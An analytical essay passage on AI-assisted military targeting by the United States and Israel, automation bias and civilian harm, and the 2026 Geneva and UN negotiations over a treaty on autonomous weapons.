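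Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of old data is itself evidence that the United States did not take all feasible precautions. This seems right, because officers had time before the attack to buy a recent commercial image, which would have shown the pitch.

### How well people check a machine's advice

There is no public figure for how long American officers spent on each target in Iran. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, but other staff were supposed to review the targets afterwards. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once and had prepared targets in advance. Checking each target for an extra hour would have taken 125 people one eight-hour day, or the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team about six months of working days.

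A longer review helps only if the reviewer is looking for mistakes. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft, and some had a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it noticed the event only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias. Targeting officers have more training than students, but the officers who expected Maven to flag old data seem to have made much the same mistake.

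Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that automation bias makes the difference between targeting advice and autonomous weapons superficial. She adds that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for such weapons, they must be too unreliable to advise on targets. That goes too far, because a person with enough time and information can reject bad advice, but the distinction holds only if the person does so. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male is not exercising human control, since he doesn't learn enough to understand the attack or answer for it.

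### Better information or cheaper strikes

Defenders of fast targeting can point out that delay is also dangerous, because a missile launcher that survives for another hour may kill people. One of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Software that combines many sources might also show that a supposed barracks has a playground. This is a good argument for a country under attack, as Israel was in October 2023. It is weaker for the Iran campaign, because the United States and Israel struck first.

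Critics reply that easier targeting encourages an army to attack more. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets and gets 4 wrong. Better software then cuts its error rate to 1 percent, but the army now strikes 1,000 targets and gets 10 wrong. To make no more mistakes than before, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.4 percent.

This criticism applies only if the army uses its new speed to attack more targets, rather than just to finish the same list sooner. In Gaza it seems to have attacked more. According to +972, the Israeli army had previously reserved this kind of strike on a family home for senior commanders, but in this war it also targeted junior members this way.

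The software and the people in charge contributed different things:

| What happened | What the software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Israel marked up to 37,000 people | Scored the population | Set the cut-off and included junior militants |
| Officers spent 20 seconds on a name | Supplied names quickly | Required no check of the intelligence |
| Israel accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Estimated who was at home | Set the number |
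| The US hit 1,000 targets in a day | Shortened the preparation of lists | Demanded an overwhelming first attack |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school | Nothing | Cut the staff and left them out of the planning |

People made the decisions that did the most harm, and they could have decided differently with the same software. But the software greatly increased the effect of some of those decisions. Without Lavender, permission to kill junior militants in their homes would have led to far fewer strikes, because analysts could not have identified so many of them by hand.

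### What strength did not guarantee

In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, predicted that the United States would use military AI more ethically than its adversaries. He reasoned that American society is Judeo-Christian and "we have a moral compass" (Kristian, 2023, *When AI goes to war*). His prediction would hold only if the country kept its own limits once it had the technology.

Israel and the United States both weakened their own limits, and neither did so because it was losing a war. Fear and anger after the deadliest attack in its history may explain Israel's decision, but they don't explain the American one, because Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams in 2025, before the war with Iran. American military superiority also made such cuts less risky for Americans, since a country faces few consequences for killing civilians by mistake when its enemy can't reach its cities.

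Before Hegseth cut the civilian-harm programme, he asked top commanders about it, and all of them wanted to keep it, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Harold Lasswell feared that specialists in violence would take over from elected leaders, but in this case the specialists wanted more restraint than the politicians did. By August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

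Voters can remove a government that breaks its own limits, but they need to know what it did. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report on the Minab strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon also stopped helping members of Congress visit Central Command's region unless Hegseth personally approved. In late November, after the elections, The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon had still not explained the strike.

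American institutions partly worked. Military investigators blamed their own side within two weeks, and officials told journalists what the Pentagon would not publish. Members of Congress have also tried to force the release of the Minab report. One House proposal would require the Pentagon to hand it over within 30 days of finishing it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but in October the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. Iran's government gave its own victims much less of an accounting. The same United Nations investigators found that it had committed crimes against humanity while suppressing protests, and that the death toll was probably far higher than it admitted.

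## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

Israel and the United States each set their own limits on AI-assisted targeting, and each loosened them without needing anyone else's agreement. A treaty would make loosening such limits harder. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Governments adopted the convention in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The limits are in separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 members make decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, members have not adopted a new law on weapons in 30 years. They agreed on a protocol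 in 2003, but it concerns clearing up unexploded munitions and did not ban any weapon. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions made a separate treaty outside the convention in 2008.

The talks on autonomous weapons were informal until 2016, when members set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but no binding rules. At the convention's five-yearly review in 2021, Russia, the United States and others blocked binding limits, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In 2023 members told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", which means roughly the contents of a treaty, without a promise to adopt one.

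While the experts worked, more states began to call for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* counted 42 in September 2025. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported over 70 by March 2026.

### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Most of these states want a two-part treaty that would ban autonomous weapons nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. The experts' draft of July 2026 followed this plan, and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes its main provisions. Armies could not use an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. They would have to keep any autonomous weapon they did use under human judgement and control, test it in realistic conditions, and make sure that it identified and selected targets predictably enough.

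The ICRC supported the draft but wanted two more limits: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Suppose an army can program a drone to attack tanks, people carrying rifles, or any vehicle that enemy soldiers have used that day. The ICRC would allow the drone to attack tanks, under conditions, because a tank is always a military object. It would not allow the drone to attack the people carrying rifles. It would also not allow attacks on the vehicles, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon.

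The ICRC would also forbid using autonomous weapons to hunt people who carry rifles, because the software could kill someone who was wounded or surrendering. It fears that police forces and criminals would eventually get such weapons too. Its distinction between targeting people and targeting tanks isn't perfect, since a tank crew can also surrender, but a machine is much less likely to mistake a civilian for a tank than for a soldier. The July draft would have banned the last two uses only if the army could not carry them out within the existing law of war.

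### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later summarised the agreed elements for governments, according to a United Nations transcript:

- a working description of autonomous weapons;
- a statement that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them;
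- steps to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its use and likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The final text omits much of the July draft. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The text no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that the two countries also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

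Some delegations rejected "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, in den Bosch explained at the session on 3 September. He feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had, so he deleted the paragraph (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

France and Spain thought the final text kept the two-part structure, but Cuba complained that it did not. The ICRC said the text mostly restated general principles of existing law and did not give weapons designers and soldiers the specific guidance they need. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

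It still matters that the countries building these weapons accepted the principle of human control. But if each can interpret "control" for itself, none has given up much. The United States, for example, could probably accept the principle without changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

### The vote in New York

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. Resolutions there need only a majority to pass, and no country has a veto. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

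The resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate, but it shows how isolated the opponents are. The American position has also hardened. In 2023 the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, though that one was much easier to accept because in it the Assembly mainly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views.

### The November conference

Before the CCW's review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, which they wanted to finish within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the week, Anews reports.

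The conference opened on 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, so members could not adopt an agenda. Its delegate nevertheless promised "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its drones in Ukraine.

The president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, moved the talks behind closed doors and cancelled some formal sessions. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at him over the exclusion of several states that were not members of the convention. Members never reviewed the convention itself.

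Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to develop a non-binding instrument. Israel opposed binding rules too, according to the Greek site Infocom. In September, Israel had said little about the content of such rules, only that the CCW was the right place to continue the discussion and that the experts' report had not settled whether any rules would be binding.

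The talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November, after delegates had argued for hours over a few words, including "negotiate", which some delegations would not accept. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, they settled on "develop", while the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the word as "elaborate". The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to produce an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding.

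Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". It goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write an instrument instead of elements for one. But it is closer to the American position than to that of the seven states. In September the United States had asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, and the new mandate gives two years for that work.

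The experts will again decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding treaty in 2028. The next American president takes office in January 2029, too late to change the American position unless members extend the deadline.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security conditions. The United States wants governments to state what existing law requires and to share their practices voluntarily.

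This argument has some merit. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and it requires commanders to take feasible precautions. A commander who sent ten drones to destroy anything that moved in a valley full of refugees would violate existing law.

The case is harder when a commander has good reason to think the valley contains only tanks. Existing law does not say how recent that information must be, or how long the drones may keep searching after launch. Careful lawyers could disagree, and their armies would then follow different rules. Austria gave this as a reason for a treaty, saying a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

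The September deletions also weaken the claim that existing law is enough. Brazil complained that the final text left out a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, a ban it considers part of existing law. A government that agreed with Brazil about the law should have been willing to repeat the ban. Some opponents may sincerely disagree with Brazil, since the United States, Israel and Turkey never joined the 1977 treaty that states the underlying rule most clearly. But if so, the opponents don't all agree on what existing law requires, which makes it hard for them to argue that the law is already clear.

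Another objection is that new limits would bind only the countries that obey them. Singapore put this diplomatically in September, saying that many would consider a binding treaty the "gold standard", but that one without the states most able to build the weapons would hardly be effective. This objection is serious for a country whose likely enemy refuses to join a treaty.

Supporters reply that without a treaty, military competition will set the rules. As Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urges governments to act before the weapons become entrenched. Limits probably do become harder to impose once armies have bought the weapons and trained with them, but it would not be too late, since governments agreed to ban landmines when arsenals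 all over the world already held them.

### Do states give up only what they don't need?

If states accept limits only when they lose little by doing so, supporters of a treaty should mostly be safe countries without large arms industries. The table gives a rough classification. "Threat" means a serious risk of attack by another state, and positions are those each country took or reportedly took in 2026.

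| State | Threat | Large arms industry | Position on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Low | No | For a binding treaty |
| Brazil | Low | Yes | For a binding treaty |
| Norway | Moderate | Yes, for its size | For negotiations, ideally on a binding treaty |
| Philippines | Moderate | No | For negotiations |
| Ukraine | At war | Yes | Would accept a binding protocol |
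| South Korea | High | Yes | Prefers a non-binding agreement |
| Israel | High | Yes | Against binding rules |
| United States | Low at home | Yes | Against binding rules |
| Russia | At war by its own choice | Yes | Against any new limits |

The pattern mostly fits, since five of the seven states that proposed negotiations face no obvious enemy and sell few weapons, and one of them, Panama, has no army. An arms industry seems to predict opposition better than danger does. The United States opposed negotiations although it is one of the safest countries in the world, while the Philippines favored them despite a dangerous dispute with China at sea. This is a problem for the strength argument, because a strong and fairly safe country can accept a limit with the least risk.

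But a country's arms industry does not fully explain its position, since Brazil and Norway both export weapons and want negotiations. Arms-making countries may also oppose detailed rules partly because they know more about which rules would work in battle.

France, Germany and Britain are hard to classify. According to Antena 3, the Guardian listed them among the countries that opposed a binding law but also reported that European states supported or were open to a new protocol. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so it may object less to negotiations than to binding rules.

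The exceptions are also weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because supporting a treaty requires no sacrifice while Russia is certain to block it. Ukraine and Norway would reveal more about their views if they had to decide whether to join a treaty that was open for signature. When Finland and the Baltic states faced a similar choice about landmines, they accepted the ban in safer times and left when the danger grew. On this evidence, most states restrain themselves when they have to give up little, and the few apparent exceptions have not yet had to make a sacrifice.

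### A treaty without the great powers

Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW. One of them could invite willing governments to a separate conference, as Canada did for landmines, or they could start negotiations through the General Assembly. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states backed negotiations by September, and 70 of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership. But an Article 8 conference would presumably still need consensus to adopt anything.

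A separate treaty could be much stricter. It could ban autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC wants, and forbid members to sell them or supply parts for them. That might slow their spread to smaller armies and armed groups. Canada's landmine talks took about 14 months, so a treaty could also be ready before the experts in Geneva finish their work.

The landmine ban may be a poor guide to what a separate treaty would achieve. Its members had large stocks of mines to destroy, while most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have few or no such weapons to give up. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly launched, may be a closer comparison, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

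Public disapproval would also be harder to use against states outside the treaty. Landmines leave obvious evidence in the ground, but Russia could deny using autonomous weapons, and critics would struggle to prove that it had.

Some states that want binding rules still oppose leaving the CCW. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention includes states with different military capabilities and security interests. If supporters of binding rules left, the major powers might also write weak rules of their own and call them the standard.

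The main value of a separate treaty would therefore be to limit the spread of these weapons. It would probably do little to slow the United States, Russia or China. For now, the threat of a separate treaty may be more useful than the treaty itself, because it gives the majority some leverage in talks where any member can block agreement. If the experts again fail to agree in 2028, supporters will have much less reason to stay in the talks.

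### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China could also limit military AI between themselves, which would need two governments to agree instead of 128. Their one clear statement so far came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This promise was sensible but easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. The statement provides no way to check compliance, and it does not cover AI that warns of an attack or advises a president on how to respond. A president might make the final decision but rely on a model as prone to escalate as those in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises. Still, each side has some reason to fear that the other might automate its response, and the promise may reduce that fear a little.

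In September 2026 the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. By late November there was no public sign that the dialogue or the channel had produced a limit on weapons. The nearest thing was an American statement in Geneva that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week. The United States still refused to commit to a binding treaty.

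China's position is less clear. It abstained in October but was reportedly open to a protocol in November. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes its stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia and the United States object, China can sound willing without saying what it would accept.

Extending the nuclear promise to drones would be much harder, because jamming gives both armies a reason to want drones that can act without an operator. The two governments would also have to agree on what human control means, and China defines autonomous weapons far more narrowly than the United States does.
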